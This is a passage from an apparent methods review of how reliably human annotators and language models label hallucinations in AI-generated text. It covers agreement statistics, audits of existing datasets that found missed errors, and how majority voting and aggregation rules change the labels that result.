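Part of the advantage may come from the coefficient. Nearly every human-written text was supposed to contain an error, and free-marginal alpha rises when annotators give most items the same label, even if they have not looked closely. The ordinary alpha for error types corrects for this and ranks the three kinds of text in the same order, so the coefficient is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

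For model-written texts, agreement on whether there was an error varied about as much by model as by language. It was 0.50 for answers by Gemma 3, the largest of the five, and 0.30 for those by Qwen3-VL. By language, it ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. The French figure could reflect the language, the machine-translated questions or the habits of the 11 annotators. An agreement score for one model in one language may therefore not hold for another model or language.

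The average IoU for spans on the preselected texts was 0.42. It fell to 0.31 when overlap counted only where the annotators had also chosen the same error type. Span agreement was lowest for English (0.35) and highest for Italian and Chinese (0.43).

In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) looked at the same data character by character while preparing an entry for a contest based on SHEEP. Depending on the language, only one of the three annotators had marked 80 to 86% of the characters that were marked at all.

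That figure reflects how much text each annotator marks as well as how often they find the same errors. In the sentence about helicase, suppose Anna and Carla both mark "RNA" and Ben marks "the double helix of your RNA". All three have found the error, but 25 of the 28 marked characters (89%) were marked only by Ben. The effect is larger when one annotator highlights a paragraph. Ehsan and colleagues found that a tenth of the responses contained more than half of all marked characters.

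Ehsan and colleagues also noticed two inconsistencies in what people marked. When a model misidentified something and then described it, some marks included accurate details from the description. Annotators also marked correct general knowledge that was hard to verify from the picture, such as where it was taken. The guidelines allowed "Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was visible but not "Thailand" for an ordinary beach, and most photographs fall between these two cases.

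### Types of error

Dividing errors into narrower categories can lower percentage agreement but never raise it, because two people who choose the same narrow category also agree on any broader category that contains it. Kappa could in principle rise because it corrects for the larger number of categories, but it usually falls too. In HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for narrow ones.

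Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a steeper drop in agreement on a related task. They altered the internal state of an Italian language model to stop it from repeating a falsehood in the user's question. Two people then judged whether each of 25 new answers had been corrected. They agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.68. On a five-level scale that also distinguished partly corrected, unchanged, worse and already correct answers, they agreed on 68%, with a kappa of 0.54 (0.45 in one passage of the paper). These labels grade corrections rather than types of hallucination, and 25 answers are very few, but Davide and Collovà sensibly blamed the scale for the disagreement and based their results on the two-level version.

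In SHEEP, most of the confusion was between invention and mischaracterisation. The guidelines define an error as an invention if the thing is not in the image, and as a mischaracterisation if it is there but the text describes it wrongly. This rule works well for objects but badly for actions. The guidelines list "imagined actions unsupported by the image" under invention and a wrong activity, such as sitting instead of standing, under mischaracterisation. A sheep that is wrongly said to be grazing fits both descriptions. All three annotators of that example chose invention, while the model that had sorted the texts beforehand chose mischaracterisation.

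When an answer contains several errors, the type assigned to it also depends on which error is chosen to represent it. Mickus and colleagues used the first error each annotator marked. Using the longest error instead lowered alpha from 0.63 to 0.59 on the human-written texts and from 0.43 to 0.37 on the random answers. They were not sure why, but suspected that annotators respond differently when one mistake leads a model into a series of others, for instance by marking each mistake or the whole passage.

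Projects that need to record error types can reduce disagreement by merging categories that annotators confuse. If annotators cannot reliably separate invention from mischaracterisation, a combined category for "not what the image shows" loses some detail but gives a more dependable count. Misread text and miscounted objects have clearer boundaries because annotators can check the words or numbers against the picture.

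### Models as annotators

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often ask whether a language model could replace one of the annotators. A common test is whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

Davide and Collovà first used a language model as one of their two annotators, then replaced it with a person. On the two-level question, kappa was 0.76 between the person and the model and 0.68 between the two people. On the five-level scale, it was 0.42 with the model and 0.54 between the two people. The two-level difference means very little, because with 25 answers a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to about 22 agreements and 0.68 to about 21. The five-level difference arose because the model used only three of the five labels in 50 judgements, while one person used four and the other used all five.

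The SHEEP team had Gemma 3 name the type of error in each text and counted its choice as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen the same type. Under this lenient rule, Gemma 3 was right on 66% of the human-written texts and on 46 to 57% of the random answers, depending on which model had written them. Gemma 3 was also more accurate on the texts on which annotators agreed more.

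Ehsan and colleagues compared the marks of five models with those of the three SHEEP annotators by counting how many models and how many annotators had marked each character.

| Models that flagged the character | Average number of people who marked it | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5,260 |

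Characters flagged by more models tend to have been marked by more people, so disagreement among models is a useful sign of where people are likely to disagree. But the first row, text that none of the five models flagged, contains so many characters that it accounts for about 45% of everything people marked. Some of these marks are probably on real errors that the models missed, and others are stray or overlong marks by a single annotator, but the counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

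Ehsan and colleagues also combined the models by keeping the characters that at least two of them had flagged. The IoU between these characters and the human marks was 0.39 in English and 0.49 in Chinese, slightly higher than the agreement between two people in the SHEEP study (0.35 and 0.43). However, most of the models had been trained on the marks of these same annotators, and the comparison was with the combined marks of three people, on a different selection of texts. The higher values therefore don't show that models understand the task better than people do.

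A similar problem affects a result from CH-Wang and colleagues. They trained probes on a model's internal state to predict the majority label, and asked a separate professional annotator to do the same task. The annotator had seen the labels for the training examples and practised with feedback. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that were correct.

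| | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The probe did better than the professional on all three tasks, but it was trained on thousands of the original annotators' labels and could have picked up their habits, including any shared mistakes. The professional's score for news summaries is only 0.12 above guessing, which may be due more to the labels than to the professional. If three annotators split on about a third of the responses, even a careful fourth reader will often disagree with the majority.

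### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up all these results and conclude that one dataset is more reliable than another. The published numbers do not allow this, because they are different statistics. Converting some of them into the share of cases in which two annotators disagree about a whole answer changes the picture:

| Study | Published agreement | Pairs of annotators who disagree |
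|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026*, 17 models | Cohen's kappa 0.94–0.98 | At most about 3% |
| Niu and colleagues | 91.8% | 8% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Fleiss's kappa 0.39–0.55 | About 21–25% |
| Mickus and colleagues, SHEEP | Free-marginal alpha 0.41–0.57 | About 22–30% |

The 91.8% reflects more than twice as much disagreement as the 0.94, although the two figures are close. The lowest values for CH-Wang and colleagues and for SHEEP, 0.39 and 0.41, come from coefficients that treat rare labels differently, so their closeness is also misleading. If the SHEEP annotators flagged 30% of the random answers, their Fleiss's kappa would be about 0.30.

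Even the converted figures come from different annotation tasks. Niu et al. and CH-Wang et al. both included summaries of articles from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection, but the summaries came from different models. CH-Wang et al. used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and it sometimes produced a string of keywords or a list of products with prices instead of a summary. Their annotators had to decide where the summary ended before they could check it.

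The effect of training is especially hard to isolate because none of these studies gave the same texts to trained and untrained people. The SHROOM annotators had only written instructions, and their votes were often split. CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot with 17 annotators, studied their mistakes and revised the guidelines, but their annotators still disagreed often.

Agreement also depends on when it is measured. CH-Wang et al. and Davide and Collovà calculated their kappas before anyone resolved the disagreements, so the figures measure agreement between independent labels. Agreement is nearly always higher after discussion, but this mostly shows that the annotators resolved their differences.

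In the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 27 of the 64 evaluations did not report how well their annotators agreed. Some may have had only one annotator per text, and others may have left the figure out for lack of space. But a team whose annotators disagreed badly has more reason to omit the figure than a team with a kappa of 0.9, so the published figures are likely to be better than a typical project would achieve. A new project that gets 0.4 on unselected model output may therefore be less unusual than it appears from the literature.

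## The errors that annotators miss

A dataset can have a good agreement score and still contain many wrong labels. To find out how many, researchers have rechecked some of the texts in finished datasets. In most of these audits, a language model flags possible mistakes and people decide which are real. This costs less than having people read everything twice, and the model may detect errors that a second reader would also miss.

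### Errors in texts that annotators had passed

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, audited part of DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained the errors in summaries that did not match their source. The team asked GPT-4o to find as many errors as possible, then checked its suggestions and removed the false ones. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their source, 128 contained at least one error.

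Annotators also missed errors in summaries they flagged. One summary named the loser of a world title match as "Australia's Scott Noppert". The annotator noted that the article did not name the title, then wrote "etc." to cover everything else, so nobody recorded that the article did not give the loser's nationality either.

The team dropped 181 summaries because they could not decide whether GPT-4o's suggestion was right. One of these summaries said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the space station, while the source said that "the time came for his departure". Only 284 of the 500 summaries first labelled "consistent" kept that label, which means that about 88 of the 500 were among those dropped. A more attentive annotator would not have settled the dropped cases, because the difficulty lay in the wording or the definition.

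Annotators have more chances to miss errors in longer texts. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), 20 people checked 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Eight were medical experts, six were students training for medical professions and six were AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged it section by section. GPT-5 also judged the sections.

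Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly because the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker reviewed each section. The fact-checkers were online workers who had passed a test on finding errors and citing valid sources. The table shows the share of errors recorded in the resulting labels that the annotators and GPT-5 had found.

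| | Errors found, by the doctors' labels | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their judgements, before reading anyone's comments, the doctors saw an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. GPT-5 did much better than the annotators but missed some errors that they had caught.

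Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and the mental health of young adults. Doctors found an error in 51 (78%) of the 65 sampled sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed. The MedExpert team probably didn't mean to label some of these errors, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a prenatal test. Others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after that test.

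### False alarms among the wrong labels

Annotators also flag text that contains no errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 relabel them. If the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two experts judged the example separately, without seeing either verdict, and then discussed any differences.

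| Dataset | What the original label records | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Whether a summary matches its article | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Whether a reply matches a given passage | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Whether Wikipedia supports a claim | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

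These percentages correspond to 182 disagreements, and the experts judged the models correct in 84 of them, slightly under half. When the models' confidence was above 95%, they were correct in over two thirds of the disagreements.

False alarms made up 58% of the wrong labels. In one example from BEGIN, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent. DeFacto seems to have had fewer mistakes of this kind. Peisakhovsky and colleagues analysed a sample of 655 recorded errors and removed 21 (3%) because the summary was right.

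The published agreement scores gave little indication of how many labels were wrong. MNBM, BEGIN and VitaminC all reported a kappa or alpha of about 0.7, but in the sample 17% of MNBM's labels were wrong, compared with 21% of BEGIN's and 8% of VitaminC's. The three scores are not strictly comparable. In VitaminC, for instance, most labels came from the people who wrote the claims, and other annotators checked only 2,000 of them.

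### What corrected labels do to scores

In tests by Nahum and colleagues, correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first place among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the team had trained on examples with the original labels, fell from second place to eighth, probably because it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

Part of GPT-4's rise came from the method of correction. The experts rechecked only examples whose label differed from the combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so every correction changed a label to match that verdict. If the models and the original annotators had made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed. The corrected scores are probably more accurate than the old ones, but they favour the models that helped choose which examples the experts checked.

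The study of medical answers contains a more extreme case. Annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections with unanimous labels as the reference, 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct. When they added the adjudicated sections, 90% were correct. The 90% figure is somewhat too high, because GPT-5's flags had determined which sections went to the adjudicators. In fresh runs of GPT-5 and of Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose flags nobody had adjudicated, between 81% and 83% of flags were still correct.

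### Why people overlook errors

**Expertise.** In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues compared 30 people who had studied medicine or health with 30 who had not. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer health questions and to put a hallucination into about three quarters of the answers. Each participant judged 50 answers in two hours. The table gives the share of correct judgements for both groups and for GPT-4.

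| Source of the questions | Medical experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 81% | 67% | 57% |
| Questions from the public to a US medical library | 59% | 51% | 57% |
| Questions about medicines | 73% | 58% | 55% |

The experts did better on all three sets, so medical knowledge helps, but the scores were poor. Someone who answered "hallucination" every time would have been right in about 74% of cases, and the experts beat that only on the first set. Some of the planted hallucinations were debatable. When asked what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum, GPT-3.5 wrote, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." This is labelled a hallucination in the dataset because it does not properly answer the question, but a doctor who saw no false statement in it could reasonably disagree.

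Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels. This cannot describe the same judgements as the experts' best result of 81%, because kappa is never higher than percentage agreement. GPT-5's performance on medical answers shows that the GPT-4 results are out of date as a guide to what models can do.

In Cecil and Freedman's study, by contrast, the medical experts seemed to do worse than the other annotators. Measured against the doctors' labels, the experts found 12% of the errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. One likely reason is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for every answer, while the experts could rely on what they knew. The experts in the MedHalu study said they used both their own knowledge and medical websites. The groups in Cecil and Freedman's study judged different selections of sections,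 so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a project gains more from requiring annotators to check claims than from hiring doctors without requiring them to check.

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds to look for a wrong word in a short description of a picture. Five people checked each description, which contained either one wrong word or none. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of the five found it, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the group typically needed more than 12 seconds. The final dataset has 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones.

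The obvious errors tended to concern the whole scene, while the ones people often missed tended to concern a detail, such as an object's material or position. For one picture, everyone noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only one person in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood.

Nobody did the task without a time limit, so we can't tell from the study how many more errors people would have found with more time. The limit probably wasn't why people missed the error about the boat, because the median response took 2.3 seconds and most people answered with more than 12 seconds left. They knew that any description might contain an error, but this one evidently sounded right. Annotators of real datasets usually have minutes instead of seconds, but they also have much more text to read, and most of it is correct.

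Even careful readers miss errors. The two experts who re-judged examples for Nahum and colleagues initially agreed on only 76% of them. When they discussed the rest, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had seen a problem that the other had missed.

A reader who finds an answer sensible as a whole may not examine each claim in it. Cecil and Freedman found that most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible overall rating for accuracy contained at least one section with an error. Among short answers in which every section had an error, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate". It is therefore better to ask annotators for a verdict on each section than for one on the whole answer, although the annotators in this study gave both and still missed most of the errors.

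Confident wording can also make annotators miss errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that the assertiveness of a text skewed how many factual errors annotators thought it had. They used models from that time, and none of the later audits varied the tone of the text, so the strength of the effect with current chatbots is unclear. It would matter most for definitions that require a confabulation to sound confident, because annotators would be worst at finding the very errors they were asked to label.

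### How far the audits can be trusted

People who see a suggestion before they decide tend to move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* reports this effect in paid online workers who saw a language model's suggestions while labelling deliberately ambiguous texts. It does not establish whether experts would resist the effect better. In an audit, anchoring would lead adjudicators to confirm errors that do not exist.

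*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) is the audit most exposed to this problem. The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on QAGS-C and SummEval, two expert-labelled datasets of news summaries. Two of them then judged 41 summaries from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval on which the models and the dataset label did not all agree. When the two models agreed with each other against the label, the two researchers sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. The rate differed clearly depending on what the models had concluded.

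| Joint verdict of the two models | Adjudicators agreed, QAGS-C | Adjudicators agreed, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| There is an error that the label missed | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| There is no error, although the label reports one | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The adjudicators accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both models had reported. The models may have been right, since checking one marked phrase against an article is fairly easy. But the adjudicators could see each model's reasoning and the phrase it had marked, while they had only the label from the original annotation. They had no previous experience with the subject and relied on their own ideas of what a hallucination is. All of this would make a well-argued objection hard to reject.

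The tie-breaking rule also helped the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, Atasoy and colleagues took the majority of five labels: the adjudicators' two, the models' two and the original one. When both models had rejected the original label, they needed only one adjudicator to agree with them for a majority.

In the DeFacto audit, the prompt told GPT-4o that every summary was inconsistent with its source, including those that annotators had passed. This encourages a model to suggest errors even where there are none, so human reviewers had to decide which were real. Two people reviewed the suggestions for 150 of the examples and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Both had read the same suggestions, which could have anchored their judgments in the same way.

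The doctors in Cecil and Freedman's study gave a first opinion before reading any comments, so we can see how much the comments changed their judgements. They reported an error in 65% of their first judgements and in another 20% after reading the comments. Those 20 points are weak evidence, because the instructions for the second step asked the doctors to assume that the comments were correct. If none of those later errors was real and the annotators had missed all of them, excluding them would raise the annotators' share of errors found from 21% to roughly 28%. The annotators would still have missed most of the errors that the doctors found on their own. Even the first opinions were not fully blind, because the doctors knew that earlier reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt.

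Some apparent misses arise because the two groups had different rules. The first annotators' guidelines said that they did not need to verify references, so an annotator could ignore an invented journal article and still be following instructions. The doctors were told to treat a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations came up in 21% of the sections in which the doctors found an error.

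In three of the four audits, the people who settled the labels also wrote the paper. They knew the task well, but a team that sets out to show that a dataset has mistakes will tend to read doubtful cases as mistakes, even in good faith. Cecil and Freedman hired outsiders, who did not agree much with each other either. When two doctors judged the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because nearly all their verdicts were "error".

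All four audits concentrated on disputed cases, so their results do not carry over to whole datasets. The doctors found errors in 83% of the sections they adjudicated, but the rate across all sections must be far lower. The selection also hides errors, because adjudicators rechecked very few of the texts that both the annotators and the model had passed. Models tend to miss details that are true but absent from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed in their tests, and 102 were of this kind, like "helicase" in the answer about cells. When people replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false ones. An audit that relies on a model to find candidates will therefore undercount unsupported claims that happen to be true, which matters for a dataset about faithfulness but hardly at all for one about factuality.

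The audits are good evidence that annotators miss many errors, because the doctors found so many before reading any comments. The exact rates are much less certain.

### What a blind audit would need

A better audit would start with a random sample of the whole dataset, including texts that everyone had passed. Adjudicators from outside the project would apply the original guidelines without knowing the original label or whether anyone had disputed it. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues came closest, since they saw neither the label nor the models' verdict, but they were authors on the paper and judged only disputed examples.

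Blind adjudicators may miss the same errors as the first annotators. They need help from a model at some point, and the timing matters. For *WhoSaidIt (2026)*, a project on what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. The model's answers still included clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. If a project records annotators' judgements before and after they see the model's answer, readers can see how many labels changed.

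That would still not show which of the changes were right. Researchers could test this by mixing in false suggestions, written in the same style as the real ones, about sentences they know to be correct. If adjudicators accepted one in ten of these, researchers could reasonably suspect that a similar share of the confirmed errors was not real.

Planted errors can test for missed errors, because the researchers know where they are even if nobody finds them. Cecil and Freedman instructed GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error in 140 of the answers it wrote. Their adjudicators received 35 sections that should have contained such an error but where neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported one. GPT-4.1 may not always have inserted the error, so researchers who wanted to count misses this way would first have to confirm that each one was there.

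### When everyone misses the same error

If Anna, Ben and Carla all overlook "RNA" in the answer about cells, their miss does not lower the agreement score, and the organisers see no split vote that would alert them to it.

Shared misses of this kind are common among untrained annotators. Nahum and colleagues had three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge each of 400 examples. When all three called an example consistent, they were wrong 38% of the time, whether measured against the original or the corrected labels. The researchers had already rejected nearly half of the submitted work for poor quality. The workers' kappa was only 0.07, so in this case the agreement score did show that the labels might be unreliable.

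Trained annotators can also miss the same errors. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top mark for consistency. In 56 of the 100 disputed summaries that Atasoy and colleagues re-judged, the adjudicators found an error that all three experts had missed. Anchoring may have inflated this number, but shared misses would be rare among these disputed summaries only if anchoring accounted for nearly all 56.

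Many projects send a text to an adjudicator only when the annotators disagree, which does not catch errors that all of them missed. In the study of medical answers, 402 sections would have gone to review under that rule. Another 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged would have entered the dataset as free of errors.

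## What happens when three annotators vote

Adjudicators are expensive, so many projects count votes instead. If at least two of three annotators flag an answer, the project labels it a hallucination; otherwise, it labels the answer error-free. How much this improves on a single annotator depends on how often each annotator is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The accuracy of a majority

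Suppose each of three annotators labels an answer correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. All three are right with probability *p*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any of the three could be the one who gets it wrong. The majority is correct in both cases, so its accuracy is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right is 0.512 (all three right) + 0.384 (exactly two right) = 0.896. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. The improvement is much smaller when annotators are right 60% of the time, and voting increases the error rate when they are right less than half the time.

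| One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, applies only if one answer is correct regardless of how people vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). The claim that the double helix consists of RNA meets this condition because it is false whatever annotators think. A mild exaggeration may not meet it, and then a two-to-one vote shows only which reading was more common among these three annotators.

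The theorem also requires annotators to be right more often than not and to make their mistakes independently. People who work alone can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Annotators also share guidelines and a reference. If the reference wrongly gives "RNA", all three will probably pass the false claim, and three votes will be little more reliable than one.

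The formula also assumes that the three annotators are equally accurate. If Anna is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The project would do better using Anna's labels alone, if the people running it knew she was the best annotator. Some statistical models estimate each annotator's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly.

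Choosing better annotators can matter more than adding votes. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people check long summaries, tested candidate annotators on summaries with planted errors. Workers from Mechanical Turk judged 62% of them correctly, while freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90% correctly. By the formula, a majority of three Mechanical Turk workers would be right 68% of the time. It would take nearly 30 of them to match one freelancer, even if their mistakes were independent.

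### Misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between missing an error and flagging a true statement. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false. Each annotator, again working independently, catches 40% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| Who must flag a statement | False statements found (of 100) | True statements flagged (of 900) | Apparent error rate |
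|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator working alone | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
| At least two of three | 35 | 6 or 7 | 4.2% |
| Any one of three | 78 | 128 | 20.7% |
| All three | 6 | Fewer than 1 | 0.7% |

Majority voting removes most of the false alarms. About 84% of the statements flagged by a majority are actually false, compared with 47% of those flagged by one annotator. Majority voting also finds fewer errors than one annotator does, because two annotators must flag the same false statement and each of them misses most false statements.

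Overall accuracy still rises, from 89.5% to 92.9%, because 900 of the 1,000 statements are true. But 92.9% is only 2.9 percentage points above the accuracy an annotator would get by accepting every statement unread.

The formula for *p* also overestimates the gain. With *p* = 0.895, it predicts 96.9% instead of 92.9%. It treats mistakes as equally likely on every statement, but these annotators mislabel 60% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones, so their mistakes tend to fall on the same statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that addresses this by requiring voters to be competent in each possible situation. For example, judges must be right more often than not about both guilty and innocent defendants. For annotators, this means a majority finds more errors than one person only if each annotator catches more than half of them.

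Real annotators often fall short of that. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, individual annotators found about a fifth of the errors. If three such annotators voted and missed errors independently, a majority of them would find only about a tenth of the errors.

The best rule depends on how the flags will be used. The majority's flags are much more often correct, so they suit a project that needs to give a detector clear examples of false statements. A project that needs to find as many errors as possible can have an adjudicator check every statement flagged by at least one annotator. In the example, the adjudicator would read 207 statements instead of 1,000, and 78 of the 100 false ones would be among them. Those 207 flags would make poor final labels, because most of them are wrong.

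The apparent error rate also depends on the voting rule. The true rate in the example is 10%, but the same annotators reading the same statements give rates from 0.7% to 20.7%. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose that none of the annotators can spot half of the errors, perhaps because spotting them requires knowledge that none of them has, and that each annotator catches 80% of the other half. Each annotator still catches 40 of the 100 false statements, so testing any one of them would give the same result as before, but the votes would come out very differently.

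| Who must flag a statement | Found if misses are independent | Found if half the errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator working alone | 40 | 40 |
| At least two of three | 35 | 45 |
| Any one of three | 78 | 50 |
| All three | 6 | 26 |

A second or third annotator often catches errors the first overlooked if their misses are independent, but mostly finds the same errors again if they share blind spots. When blind spots are shared, the majority does better than before because the visible errors are now easy to find. However, no voting rule can find more than 50 errors, even with a hundred more annotators who have the same gap in their knowledge.

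If the false alarms stay the same, Fleiss's kappa is also higher in the second case, at 0.35 rather than 0.14, because the annotators flag the same statements more often. Organisers who saw only the two kappas would prefer the annotators with the shared blind spot. If every flagged statement went to an adjudicator, that group would find 50 errors, compared with 78 for the other.

When researchers know the right answers, they can check whether annotators share mistakes. If half the items contain errors, every annotator has the same accuracy *p* on both kinds of item, and mistakes are independent, then two annotators agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and kappa is (2*p* − 1)². The freelancers in *LongEval* were 90% accurate, which predicts a kappa of 0.64, but their actual kappa was 0.71. For the Mechanical Turk workers, the predicted kappa is 0.06 and the actual kappa was 0.15. Both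 groups agreed more than independent mistakes would explain, so annotators within each group probably overlooked some of the same errors. A small sample or an uneven mix of items could also produce differences of this size.

### Two benchmarks with opposite rules

Researchers who test hallucination detectors often take their labels from *TRUE* (2022), a collection of 11 datasets converted to the same yes/no format. The original annotators had answered different questions on different scales, so each dataset needed its own conversion rule.

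QAGS-C and SummEval, the two datasets of news summaries that Atasoy and colleagues audited, use different rules to combine three annotators' judgments. In QAGS-C, three people judged each sentence of a summary. A sentence counts as consistent with the article if at least two of them said it was, and a summary is consistent if all its sentences are. In SummEval, three experts rated the consistency of each whole summary from 1 to 5. A summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5, so a single 4 is enough to make it count as inconsistent.

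SummEval's rule is stricter, yet only 18.4% of its summaries are labelled inconsistent, compared with 51.9% in QAGS-C. The main reason is probably the summaries themselves. All those in QAGS-C come from a single system, which had the third-lowest average consistency rating in SummEval. Several other systems in SummEval copy whole sentences from the article, which leaves little room for invention.

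Voting on sentences can also give a different result from voting on summaries. Suppose a summary has three sentences. Anna flags only the first, Ben only the second and Carla only the third. All three believe that the summary contains an error, but no sentence has two votes against it, so the summary counts as consistent under the QAGS-C rule. If they had voted on the summary as a whole, all three would have called it inconsistent. This cannot happen in MNBM, another dataset in the collection, because its summaries are one sentence long.

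The QAGS-C annotators were crowdworkers, not experts as Atasoy and colleagues describe them. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) report in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that they hired workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 98%. Workers had to explain each decision. They failed the quality checks if they took less than 30 seconds or misjudged both a sentence copied from the article and a garbled mixture of two sentences. Those who passed earned a dollar per summary.

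These checks are sensible, but they mostly catch people who are not trying. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51. If a quarter of the labels were "not consistent", that alpha would mean the three crowd workers split two to one on about 28% of sentences, with one worker's vote deciding each of those labels.

Such details easily get lost when researchers reuse a dataset, and some papers never report them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from computational linguistics papers. The papers described the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%.

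Wang, Cho and Lewis later scored each summary by the share of its sentences that passed a majority vote, rather than giving the whole summary a yes/no label. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes an automatic measure of summary quality, averages the individual yes and no votes. The table applies the three methods to two imaginary summaries of three sentences each. In Summary A, all three annotators accept the first two sentences and two reject the third. In Summary B, one annotator rejects each sentence.

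| Method | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that pass by majority (Wang, Cho and Lewis) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Every sentence must pass (*TRUE*) | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Share of all votes that are "yes" (*HaRiM+*) | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Summary B gets a perfect score under the first two methods but scores worse than the other summary under the third. All three methods are legitimate ways to use the votes. Averaging treats a lone objection as weak evidence of an error, which is reasonable if annotators miss many errors, while majority voting treats it as noise, which is reasonable if they raise many false alarms.

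The three experts who rated summaries for *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had all written about automatic summarisation, two for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. They worked in two rounds. In the second, they revisited ratings that differed by more than two points and could see what the others had given. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71.

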